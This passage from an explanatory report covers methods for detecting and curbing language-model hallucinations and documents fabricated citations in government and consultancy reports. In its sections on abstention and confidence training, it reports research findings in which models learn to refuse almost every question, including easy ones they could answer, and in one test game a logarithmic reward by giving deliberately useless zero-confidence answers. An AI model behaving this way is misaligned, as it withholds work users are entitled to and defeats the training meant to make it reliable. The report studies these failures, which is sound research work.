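Comparing every claim with its source is slow, so developers have tried to automate part of the work. Some methods estimate how doubtful an answer is, some train the model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, and others check the text after the model has written it. All of them miss some errors and reject some correct answers, and it is misleading to report how often one happens without the other.

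### Asking the same question ten times

A model with no firm answer to a question tends to give different answers when asked again. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* turns this into a measure of doubt. The software asks the model the same question ten times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary. A language model then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "2019" and "The FDA approved it in 2019" count as the same answer to the earlier Ebola question. If a share *p*ᵢ of the answers falls into group *i*, the semantic entropy is

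*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

Suppose nine of ten answers give 2019 and the other gives 2020. The entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.33. If four give 2019, three give 2018 and three give 2020, it is 1.09. The entropy ranges from zero, when all ten agree, to 2.30, when all ten differ. The software flags the answer as doubtful when the entropy is above a chosen threshold.

Without the grouping, ten wordings of one correct answer would look like disagreement. The study measured the benefit with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Across 30 combinations of question sets and models, all now obsolete, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer is true. The software sometimes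 groups answers wrongly. For example, it treated answers that dated the launch of a television service to 1998 as conflicting with answers that gave 1 October 1998.

Semantic entropy only measures whether the answers agree. A model that has learned a widely copied mistake may repeat it every time, and the entropy will then be zero. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested this by sampling 15 extra answers to each question and classing an error as self-consistent if they all meant the same thing. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, where guessing would score 0.5. It can do worse than guessing because self-consistent errors hardly vary, while some correct answers do.

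Larger models in the study made fewer errors that varied across repeated answers, but no fewer errors that stayed the same. Those models are old, but most of GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes in the repeated tests described earlier also stayed the same.

### Reading doubt from the model's internal state

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical method that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. A probe, which is a small program that converts the numbers inside the model at a given token into a score, needs no extra samples.

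Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict whether a question would produce high semantic entropy. The training needs no list of correct answers, and the probe can give a score before the model writes its first token. As a check, the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's scores fell too. On unfamiliar types of question, these probes did better than probes trained on correctness, but not as well as full sampling. Because they predict semantic entropy, they presumably miss self-consistent errors too. Probes trained on correctness are less affected. In tests by Tan and colleagues, they had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors when the training and test questions came from the same dataset.

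Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes to detect hallucinations in longer text. They had Claude search the web and label the names, dates and citations in thousands of model answers as supported or not, then trained the probes on these labels. The probes score each token as the model produces it, so an interface could highlight a doubtful name as it appears. For Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy adapted to long text.

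Even with an AUROC of 0.90, the probe makes many mistakes. When set to wrongly flag 10% of the supported items, it caught about 70% of the hallucinated ones. In a briefing with 200 names, dates and citations, 20 of them wrong, it would flag about 14 of the wrong items and 18 of the correct ones. The researchers also used the probe to stop the model mid-answer and output "I don't know" instead. On SimpleQA, reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers, which they consider too many for practical use.

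Only the developer can attach a probe to a closed model, but others could run the finished text through an open model that has one. When Obeso and colleagues tried this with pairs of open models, the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than with a probe on the model that wrote the text, though all the probes did worse on text from larger models. The probes were also designed to detect invented items, so they could easily miss a false claim that connects a real judgment with a real law.

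### Rewarding abstention

Training can make a model more cautious. *TruthRL* (2025) gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The training program generates several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In an experiment in *KARL* (2026) that used ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, abstention quickly fell to zero.

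Penalizing wrong answers can also make a model far too cautious. Suppose a model gets 30% of its training questions right. Under the TruthRL rewards, answering everything scores an average of −0.4 per question, while refusing everything scores 0. The best policy is to refuse only the questions it will probably get wrong, but training can instead lead the model to refuse nearly everything, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a mixture of easy and hard questions and tracked 500 of the easy ones. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from nearly 1 to less than 0.01. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

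The hard questions caused the collapse. When the researchers removed the rewards for those questions and left everything else the same, the model kept answering the easy ones. The model's tendency to answer is shared across both kinds of question, so penalties on the hard ones also make it less likely to answer the easy ones. Once the model almost never answers, it produces hardly any correct answers for training to reinforce. A developer might not notice the collapse, because the average reward rises towards zero as it happens. A single run with a larger model also collapsed, and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

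Other teams have used similar rewards without this problem. Che and colleagues argue that the collapse occurs only if answering every question in the training set loses points on average. The reward for abstaining can also be adjusted. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which covers models that search the web, sets a lower reward for abstaining on questions the model usually gets right, and lowers it further if the model refuses too often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" cut wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

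### One model for several levels of caution

A fixed penalty gives a fixed level of caution. Kalai and colleagues proposed putting a confidence target in the prompt instead, but it proved hard to train models to follow one. In one attempt, the model's behaviour hardly changed with the target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, later traced the failure to a step in the training arithmetic.

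If half the responses in a group are wrong and half abstain, a 1-point penalty for errors gives rewards of −1 and 0, each 0.5 from the average. A 9-point penalty gives −9 and 0, each 4.5 from the average. The standard training method divides these distances by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.5 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. Both cases then give −1 for errors and +1 for abstentions, so the ninefold difference in penalties is lost. The RLEC method leaves out the division. It also gradually scales down the rewards at high targets, which would otherwise dominate the training.

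The method worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. As the target accuracy in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the model's average abstention rate across eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%. Its average accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the requested 90%. Multiplying these averages gives a rough count of what the extra caution gained and lost, which the table compares with two other cases.

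| Change | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Right answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| From o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini (SimpleQA, 2025) | 75 → 26 | 24 → 22 |
| RLEC target from 10% to 90% (eight tests, 2026) | 26 → 10 | 55 → 41 |
| Fixed penalty that led to collapse (typical easy question, 2026) | about 5 → 0 | about 95 → 0 |

The rows use different models and questions, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They do show that a lower error count means little by itself. The collapsed model has the fewest errors in the table but is useless. The RLEC model avoided about 16 errors but lost about 14 right answers. The trade-off was better at low targets. On competition mathematics, wrong answers at first fell quickly while right answers hardly changed.

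### Training a model to state its confidence

Che and colleagues would avoid the collapse by having the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. The software then withholds low-confidence answers when people use the system. A method called RLCR trains such reports. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its reward as

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. A right answer with full confidence earns 1 point. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at a confidence of 0.9, and −0.01 at 0.1.

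The formula rewards honest reports. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². Its derivative with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), so the penalty is lowest when *q* equals *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², which also rises as the model is right more often.

Training can fail if the penalty is logarithmic, like the one in pretraining, instead of squared. Suppose the model has a 0.2 chance of being right and reports that confidence honestly. The formula above gives an expected reward of 0.04. With a logarithmic penalty, the expected reward would be 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln 0.8, or −0.30, so the model would do better by giving a deliberately useless answer with zero confidence, for which it gets a reward of 0. This happened in a simple test in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), where the model trained with a logarithmic penalty had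 perfect calibration and an accuracy of zero. With the squared penalty, its accuracy was 34.4%.

An evaluator can check a model's stated confidence by grouping answers by confidence level and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. In an example from *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026), a group with an average confidence of 92% is right only 75% of the time, a gap of 17 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. Pesaranghader and Li recommend it because it can reveal confident errors that entropy misses. But it requires questions with known answers, and it doesn't show which answers in a group are wrong.

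Neither RLCR nor RLEC can supply missing facts. He et al. tested both on a 30-billion-parameter model, using obscure questions that it answered correctly less than 10% of the time. With either method, accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer averaged 37 percentage points below the requested level, the same as after ordinary training. RLEC scored better when errors were penalised, which suggests that it at least answered fewer of these questions.

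### Thresholds with a guarantee

Putting a confidence target in a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will meet it. A statistical guarantee requires testing the threshold on questions with known answers. Suppose a department decides in advance to accept only answers with a score above 0.9, then checks 300 randomly chosen answers above that score and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so the department can say with 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted answers is below 1%. Conformal abstention, which Che and colleagues mention as a way to set thresholds at the point of use, relies on a similar test with known answers.

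The guarantee covers the average error rate on questions like those in the test. It doesn't apply to a single figure in a briefing, and it no longer holds if the developer updates the model or analysts start asking about a new law. It also doesn't cover how many correct answers the threshold rejects. The test requires experts to check 300 answers, which a small department may find harder than choosing the software.

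### Checking a finished text claim by claim

A program can also check text after a model has written it, using evidence the model may not have had. It typically splits the text into claims, searches for evidence on each, and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports the claim. Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches, so this method takes a lot of computation.

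Errors can enter at every step. For example, a program might split the sentence "In a trial with 400 tenants in Leeds, a rent subsidy cut evictions by 12%" into "there was a trial with 400 tenants in Leeds" and "a rent subsidy cuts evictions by 12%". The second claim is broader than the original. A search may then miss the trial report or find an outdated page. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, also identifies splitting and evidence as sources of error, and adds that a model used as a judge can itself hallucinate.

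Obeso and colleagues' web-search labelling checks names, dates and similar items rather than whole claims. To test it, they planted 904 errors in passages paraphrased from Wikipedia. The labelling caught 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. At those rates, in a document with 100 such items, ten of them wrong, it would catch about eight of the errors and wrongly flag about 14 of the 90 correct items. Obscure policy documents would probably be harder to check than Wikipedia topics, because there is less evidence to find.

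### Citation checkers and false alarms

Checking whether a cited work exists looks easier, and several scientific conferences now screen submissions for invented citations. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested how well the available checkers detect them. Their benchmark has 2,526 citations. Most of the genuine ones come from machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The false ones cover 14 types of error, such as a made-up identifier, a real title with another paper's authors, or a title with one or two words changed. Most of the false ones are altered versions of real citations, but 108 come from real incidents.

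False citations are much rarer in practice than in the benchmark. The researchers take 2% as a realistic rate for conference papers, so the table applies the measured rates to 1,000 citations, 20 of them false. The language models in the table judged each citation from memory, and newer models have since replaced them.

| Checker | False citations caught (of 20) | Genuine citations flagged (of 980) | Share of flags that are correct |
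|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the identifier (DOI) only | 4 | 42 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 151 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 403 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 3% |

Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 catch about the same number of false citations, but DeepSeek also flags more than four times as many genuine ones. Someone has to look up every flagged citation, so using DeepSeek saves little work. Gemini gives the fewest false alarms among the language models here, but it misses half of the false citations. Changing only the wording of the prompt moved the same model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the ranking.

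Recent papers cause even more false alarms. On genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76%, and eight of the models wrongly flagged between 60% and 89%. These models seem to treat papers missing from their training data as invented. An official who uses such a checker on a report about a new policy would therefore get false alarms mainly on the newest evidence. The rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, which have the latest training data among the models tested, hardly changed. These two models may be better at judging unfamiliar citations, or their training data may have included these papers, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations.

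When GPT-5.1 could make up to five database lookups per citation, the share of false citations it caught rose from 84% to 97%, but its false-alarm rate also rose, from 41% to 48%. The model often flagged a paper as soon as one database had no record of it, although no database covers everything. A better rule is to flag a citation only if all the databases lack it or if the details conflict, and to send the rest to a person.

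The best results came from a rule-based program that checked each citation against databases and passed only the uncertain ones to a language model. With Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, this combination caught 99% of the false citations and flagged 3.7% of the genuine ones. If 2% of citations were false, about one in three flagged citations would be false. The researchers developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat these results as an upper limit on performance.

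The ranking also depends on what counts as a false citation. Some would not call a real paper listed under the wrong conference a hallucination, because the error may be a typing mistake. If such cases don't count, the rule-based program alone ranks above the two-step combination. HALLMARK tests only bibliographic details. The Missouri judgment that struck down the camping ban would pass any of these checkers, because the case exists and its details are correct.

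### When the checker makes the writer's mistakes

A second model is most useful as a checker if its errors differ from the first model's. Suppose the first model makes ten errors in a text and the checker misses one in ten, so one error remains. If five of the ten errors come from a myth that both models learned from the same web pages, the checker accepts all five and misses about one in ten of the others. Five or six errors then remain in a text that readers are told a second model has approved.

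How often this happens depends on the models. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer to a question, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This is good evidence for using a model from another developer. They also added a second model's internal state to the probe checking Qwen2.5-7B. On self-consistent errors in science questions, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.87 with a larger Qwen model and to 0.88 with a larger Llama model, so most of the gain came from the second model's size and only a little from using a different model family.

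Choosing a checker from another developer may also reduce the self-preference that Queen and Zou found in models acting as judges. But rival companies train their models on much of the same web text, so a retracted study or a popular misconception can mislead both models. To catch such errors, the checker needs information that neither model learned in training, such as the retraction notice, the current statute or the original table.

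## How fabricated evidence has entered policy documents

Some official documents cite works that do not exist. Between May 2025 and August 2026, journalists, academics and lawyers found such citations in documents from the United States, Australia, Canada and South Africa. They also found incorrect citations in reports from an EU agency. Some of the publishers admitted using AI on the citations, but for others AI is only the most likely explanation.

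### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025 a commission under the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on chronic disease in children. Reporters at the news outlet NOTUS spent five days checking its 522 citations, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*. They wrote that seven of the cited works appeared not to exist, in a story that also ran in Undark as *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025). Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, instead counts four invented titles and three real articles whose findings the report misrepresented.

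One invented article, on adolescents' mental health, came with a journal, volume, issue number and DOI (the permanent identifier of a published work). The DOI led to an error page, and the volume and issue led to a different article by other people.

The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues", but the corrections went beyond formatting. The commission had originally claimed that doctors overprescribe drugs in 25% to 40% of mild asthma cases. The revised report mentions evidence of overprescription but gives no figures. The commission also weakened a claim about drug advertising and cited a 2006 study with data from 1994 to 2001. However, its original figures on adolescents' mental health were close to those in a real report by KFF, a health policy organisation. The commission had given 20–25% for anxiety symptoms and 15–20% for depressive symptoms, compared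 with KFF's 21% and 17%. A reader who knew the subject would have had no reason to doubt these numbers or the invented article cited alongside them.

Leavitt referred a question about AI to the health department, which did not reply to Tuquero's outlet, PolitiFact. Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (2026) recounts that The Washington Post found a marker that ChatGPT adds to its citations in dozens of the footnotes. The marker is strong evidence that someone used ChatGPT to find or format sources. It doesn't prove that ChatGPT invented the missing ones, since the marker can also appear with a link to a real page.

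### Deloitte's report for Australia

In December 2024, an Australian government department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a computer system that automates welfare penalties for jobseekers. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues, according to Accounting Times' *Deloitte AI debacle underscores need for government contract transparency* (2025).

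A journalist sent a list of errors in Deloitte's report to its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which later released the correspondence. Two of the cited books, both attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, do not exist. Deloitte cited one of them on five pages of its report, giving 47–9 as the book's page numbers. A law journal article attributed to Carolyn Adams did not appear to exist either. An article by Terry Carney was real, but Deloitte gave the wrong title and used it to support a point about modular system design. According to the journalist, Carney argues in the article against excessive conditions on welfare. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, adds that the report contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment.

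Deloitte explained the errors in a letter to the Department of Finance dated 2 September 2025. The client had agreed that Deloitte could use ChatGPT to analyse computer code. At the end of the project, staff also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI tool, for two publishing tasks. They had the tools shorten a summary of a court case, and they pasted in the source list and draft citations and told the tools to complete the citations in the required style. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

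The tools probably made up titles for incomplete entries, much as the biography models did with birthplaces, but Deloitte didn't say what was missing from its draft citations. MyAssist ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both now obsolete, and some leading models of late 2026 rarely invent citations.

Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client of the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the client department, replied on 8 September that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but had never mentioned generative AI as the cause. She asked the firm to correct its statement in writing.

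Accounts of the refund also conflict, mostly because they confuse the refund with the contract and Australian dollars with US dollars. Rishniw demanded the final instalment, A$97,587.11 including tax. The Department of Finance told a Senate hearing on 8 October that Deloitte had repaid A$97,587, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). That is roughly US$64,000, or about 22% of the contract, which was worth A$439,000 (US$290,000) according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). Paoli's "$290,000" is therefore the whole contract in US dollars. Accounting Times wrote that Deloitte had to "partially refund the Australian government $440,000", which readers could easily take as the size of the refund.

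Deloitte sent corrected documents on 26 September and stood by its findings. Its covering letter describes a new passage in the methodology about the agreed use of AI on computer code, but does not mention AI as the cause of the citation errors. On 14 October, Deloitte's chief executive in Australia apologised and accepted that the firm had not followed its own review and oversight processes (Deloitte, 2025).

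### Two documents in Newfoundland and Labrador

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page health staffing plan, which the province published in May 2025. Six months later, journalists reported in The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* that the plan had false citations. At least four of the cited papers did not exist, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI errors*. One listed nursing researcher Gail Tomblin Murphy with six other authors, only three of whom she had worked with. Paoli notes that Deloitte used made-up papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness.

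Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations. It told Paoli that it had not used AI to write the plan, only "to support a small number of research citations". That could mean AI searched for the papers, filled in missing details or formatted the entries. The firm promised to review every citation. In March 2026 the province was still "reviewing options related to compensation", according to the Canadian radio station CKOM.

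Earlier, in September 2025, CBC/Radio-Canada reported that the province's Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools, contained AI-generated errors. Anne Burke and Karen Goodnough, who wrote the plan, later said that the errors had probably entered the text within government, after they submitted their draft. The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* (2026) quotes an education department spokesperson who called the AI-generated citations unacceptable and promised human verification. This seems to support Burke and Goodnough's account.

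### ENISA's threat reports

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published two reports with faulty references in late 2025. One was *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, a yearly overview by Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025), and the other covered threats to public administration. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule in Germany became suspicious when links in the footnotes did not work. In one report, 26 of 492 footnotes were incorrect, according to a Der Spiegel count cited in heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*.

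A broken link alone is weak evidence of fabrication, because websites move their pages. But one supposed Microsoft address contained the name APT29, a Russian hacker group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. Someone copying the address from a browser is unlikely to have introduced that name, while a model generating addresses from memory could easily have done so. Even then, the cited page may exist at another address, so some of the 26 incorrect footnotes may refer to real sources.

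ENISA admitted "human errors" and said it had allowed AI to make "minor editorial revisions". It mentioned neither in its published corrections. The log in the yearly overview lists "References edited" for both December 2025 and January 2026. ENISA (2025) describes the changes to the other report as corrections to "some broken links and typos".

### South Africa's draft policy and a KPMG paper

South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated. That 9% share is higher than in the MAHA or ENISA reports, although reporters may have checked the shorter list more thoroughly. Tech Policy Press treats the case as a warning about research integrity in government as well as AI.

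Private advice has the same problem. In 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a paper on the benefits of AI that an investigation later found was full of AI hallucinations (Moon, 2026, *A report on the benefits of AI*).

### The US ruling on teen pregnancy grants

The US Congress set aside $101 million for teen pregnancy prevention in 2026. Three quarters of the grant money must go to copies of programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". On 23 June 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two funding notices that required grantees to teach "body literacy", broadly an understanding of how a healthy body works. Two local governments and two non-profits sued.

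Kate Talmor, one of their lawyers, looked up the seven articles that the notices cited and could not find five of them as cited. Two appeared to be invented, and three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals. Those three did not support HHS's claims either, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). For example, HHS had cited a study of infection rates among adults with several partners to support a statement about adolescents' decisions.

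In his ruling of 19 August, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the cited studies "appear either not to exist or not to support" the claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He inferred AI's involvement from the pattern. The count comes from one side's lawyer, and HHS argued that it could not discuss the merits fully at such an early stage. Crosscheck goes further than the judge in stating that he "found" that HHS had built its policy on citations that do not exist.

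The citations were also a small part of the case. Cooper concluded that the policy was probably unlawful because its terms were vague, it conflicted with evidence on abstinence-only teaching, and HHS had not explained why it was departing from earlier policy. In *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Cooper (2026) barred HHS from implementing the policy until a final ruling but did not order it to restore the grants it had already cancelled.

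### Admitted use, inference and ordinary mistakes

The publishers and contractors have acknowledged very different things, which the table separates from what others have inferred.

| Document | What the publisher or contractor acknowledged | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| MAHA report | "Formatting issues" | That ChatGPT invented the missing works |
| Deloitte, Australia | AI tools caused citation errors | Why the tools produced those titles |
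| Deloitte, Newfoundland and Labrador | AI helped with a few citations | What staff asked the tool to do |
| Education Accord | AI generated the wrong citations | That they entered the text inside government |
| ENISA reports | AI made minor edits | That AI wrote the faulty links |
| South African draft policy | The draft had to be withdrawn | That AI produced the citations |
| HHS funding notices | No admission in the ruling | That AI produced the citations |

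People make citation errors without AI. Cooper's ruling cites page 777 of a decision that begins on page 167, and gives one statute's volume number as 141 in one place and 140 in another. Crosscheck credits the appeals court in Washington, D.C. with a sentence that the ruling attributes to another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. These look like ordinary slips, and a reader can still find the sources.

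The best pre-AI figures come from the 2015 review of medical journals mentioned earlier. At its rates (25.4% for any misreporting, 11.9% for serious cases), a report with 522 citations would misreport about 133 sources, 62 of them seriously, which is far more than the seven works NOTUS could not find.

The 2015 rates, though, measure how often people misread or overstated real works, not how often they cited works that did not exist. An author can cite a nonexistent work without AI, for instance by copying a garbled entry from another paper's reference list. Human error less easily explains a citation that combines a real scholar, a real publisher and a plausible title that nobody has ever used. Several such citations in one document make AI the most likely cause, but they do not show who used it or for what.

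### Why rare errors still reach print

Suppose each citation in a document has a probability *p* of being fabricated, independently of the others. The chance that one citation is genuine is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* are genuine is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one fabricated citation is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table applies this to documents with as many citations as the HHS notices, the South African draft and the MAHA report.

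| Number of citations | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.8% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 67 | 49% | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| 522 | 99.5% | 41% | 5.1% |

A tool that invents one citation in a thousand would still put at least one fabricated citation in about four in ten documents the length of the MAHA report. The rate would have to be below about one in 10,000 to keep that risk under 5%. Better models therefore reduce fabricated citations before they make long documents safe to publish unchecked.

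The independence assumption is unrealistic. One person usually handles many citations with the same tool and prompt, so if one entry is wrong, others probably are too. Errors also tend to cluster in subjects with little published research. A single mistake can also be repeated within a document, as when Deloitte cited one nonexistent book on five pages.

For a given average rate of fabrication, clustering means that fewer documents contain fabricated citations, but those that do contain more of them on average. Suppose 100 reports have 67 citations each, and 1% of all the citations, or 67, are fabricated. If the errors were independent, about 49 of the reports would contain at least one. If instead ten of the reports came from careless teams with a 10% error rate and the other 90 had no errors, almost all of those ten would contain fabricated citations, with an average of 6.7 each.

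The South African draft fits the second pattern better. If each citation had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of six or more errors among 67 citations would be about 1 in 17,000. Either the error rate for that document was much higher or the errors had a common cause.

These documents can't show how common the problem is in government. They are known only because someone found errors in them, so their error rates are higher than those of a random sample would be. But few official reports get five days of attention from a team of reporters, so similar errors in others may go unnoticed.

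### Which step failed

Each of these citations was published because, after the last change to the text, either nobody checked it or someone did and failed to act. Outsiders then found the errors by checking the citations. The Australian finance department told the Senate that it had learned of Deloitte's errors from the press.

In the Australian case, the failure came after the expert work was finished. Staff treated the citations as a formatting task and used a tool that can alter a correct entry while reformatting it. ENISA's account of "minor editorial revisions" points to the same stage, as does the Education Accord team's claim that the errors appeared after it submitted its draft. A rule against letting AI write the report would not have prevented any of these errors, and a review completed before the final edit would have missed them. Publishers have a motive to describe their use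 of AI as minor, but Deloitte's description is detailed and came in a formal letter to a government department.

In the HHS notices, the failure seems to have occurred earlier, during the search for evidence. HHS acknowledged a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher whom Tuquero interviewed, said models often invent references when they find no match, especially if the user wants support for a specific point. An official who decides on a requirement and then asks a model for studies that back it creates this situation. The ruling does not establish that HHS staff worked this way.

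At least one DOI in the MAHA report led nowhere, which a check of the identifiers would have revealed. Neither Deloitte nor the province caught the errors in the Newfoundland staffing plan before publication, and the plan stayed online for six months before journalists found them. South Africa's government released a draft without adequately checking its citations, which journalists then checked.

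### Disclosure clauses and contract terms

Australia's Department of Finance has changed the templates that government bodies use to hire consultants, including those on the panel through which Deloitte won its contract. A government body now either allows the consultant to use AI or forbids it. If it allows AI, the consultant must explain which systems it will use, for what purposes and how much, and how it will handle data. The contract then limits the consultant to approved systems and requires it to check the quality of their output and keep detailed records.

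Newfoundland and Labrador changed its contract templates on 2 December 2025, ten days after the story about the staffing plan, and added more forms in January 2026. Suppliers must declare every intended or potential use of AI. The province can assess the risks before or after it awards a contract and can order a supplier to switch off AI functions. The procurement minister, Barry Petten, told The Independent that the government may also refuse a particular use or audit it.

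Under either set of rules, Deloitte would have had to declare its plan to use AI on citations, but it might still not have done so. The firm already had training on the limits of AI and policies on checking all output against source materials and telling clients about AI use. Its staff also knew that the client wanted to approve AI tools, because they had gone through that process for the code analysis. The new terms mostly let clients enforce rules that had failed inside the firm.

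Enforcement is difficult because breaches are hard to notice. In Canadian HR Reporter's *AI vendors and consultants*, an expert named Bagheri points out that clients can hardly see whether an individual consultant is secretly using a language model to draft text or generate citations. The Australian requirement to keep records helps more than a declaration because an auditor can compare the records with the finished report. But a consultant who hides the use of a tool will probably not record it either.

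Contract terms also cover only suppliers. ENISA edited its own reports, HHS issued its own funding notices, and the Education Accord's errors probably arose inside government. A procurement rule would not have prevented any of these errors, so officials need the same duties as suppliers. Newfoundland and Labrador has begun reviewing how its own staff use AI.

### Checking the citations

A client can protect itself by checking the citations in the final version, even if it doesn't know whether anyone used AI. Checking only a small sample is a weak safeguard. The table shows the chance that ten randomly chosen citations would have included at least one of the bad ones.

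| Document | Bad citations reported | Chance that a check of ten finds one |
|---|---|---|
| MAHA report | 7 of 522 | 13% |
| ENISA report | 26 of 492 | 42% |
| South African draft | 6 of 67 | 64% |

A reviewer who checked 50 of the MAHA report's 522 citations at random would have had only about an even chance of finding a fabricated one. Checking all 522 at two minutes each would take about 17 hours. That is little work for a national health report, but it would be a burden for a department that publishes several reports a week.

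Software can shorten the work. At the error rates measured in the earlier HALLMARK tests, the best checker would flag about 26 entries in a document like the MAHA report, seven of them false, and a person could look those up in an hour. This estimate is optimistic because the test used research papers, while government reports also cite web pages, statutes and unpublished documents that the databases don't cover. Someone still has to read the cited passages, at least for the figures and findings that a recommendation depends on.

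References need to be checked again if anyone edits them after the first check, even if only to change the citation style. Reference software that reformats stored details avoids this problem because it does not generate text.

### Who answers for the errors

After the scandal in Newfoundland and Labrador, Deloitte Canada said it was "fully responsible for the quality of our work", according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. The province's accounting regulator opened an investigation, but Brake (2026) reported in August that the regulator has no power to investigate Deloitte Inc., the legal entity that produced the plan. Meanwhile, Canada's federal government was planning to pay Deloitte to define a process for developing and deploying AI, according to Medicine Hat News (2025).

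A contract can name the person responsible for confirming that every citation exists and supports the text, and can tie payment to that confirmation. Australia recovered the final instalment because Rishniw argued that the payment depended on a report of professional quality. The instalment was less than a quarter of the fee, and the Greens called for a full refund and for bans of up to five years on suppliers that behave unethically.

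The cases offer only indirect evidence on whether such measures work. Internal policies did not stop Deloitte's staff in Australia. In the United States, HHS issued notices with untraceable citations 13 months after the public embarrassment over the MAHA report, though different officials may have written them. The new contract terms in Australia and Canada are too recent to judge by the absence of another scandal. If 5% of reports contained a fabricated citation, a government that commissioned 40 reports a year and had no safeguards would still have a 13% chance of a year without any fabricated citations. A better test would be to check every citation in a random sample of reports from before and after the change, and to publish both error rates.

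## What wrong output does to policy advice and policy uncertainty

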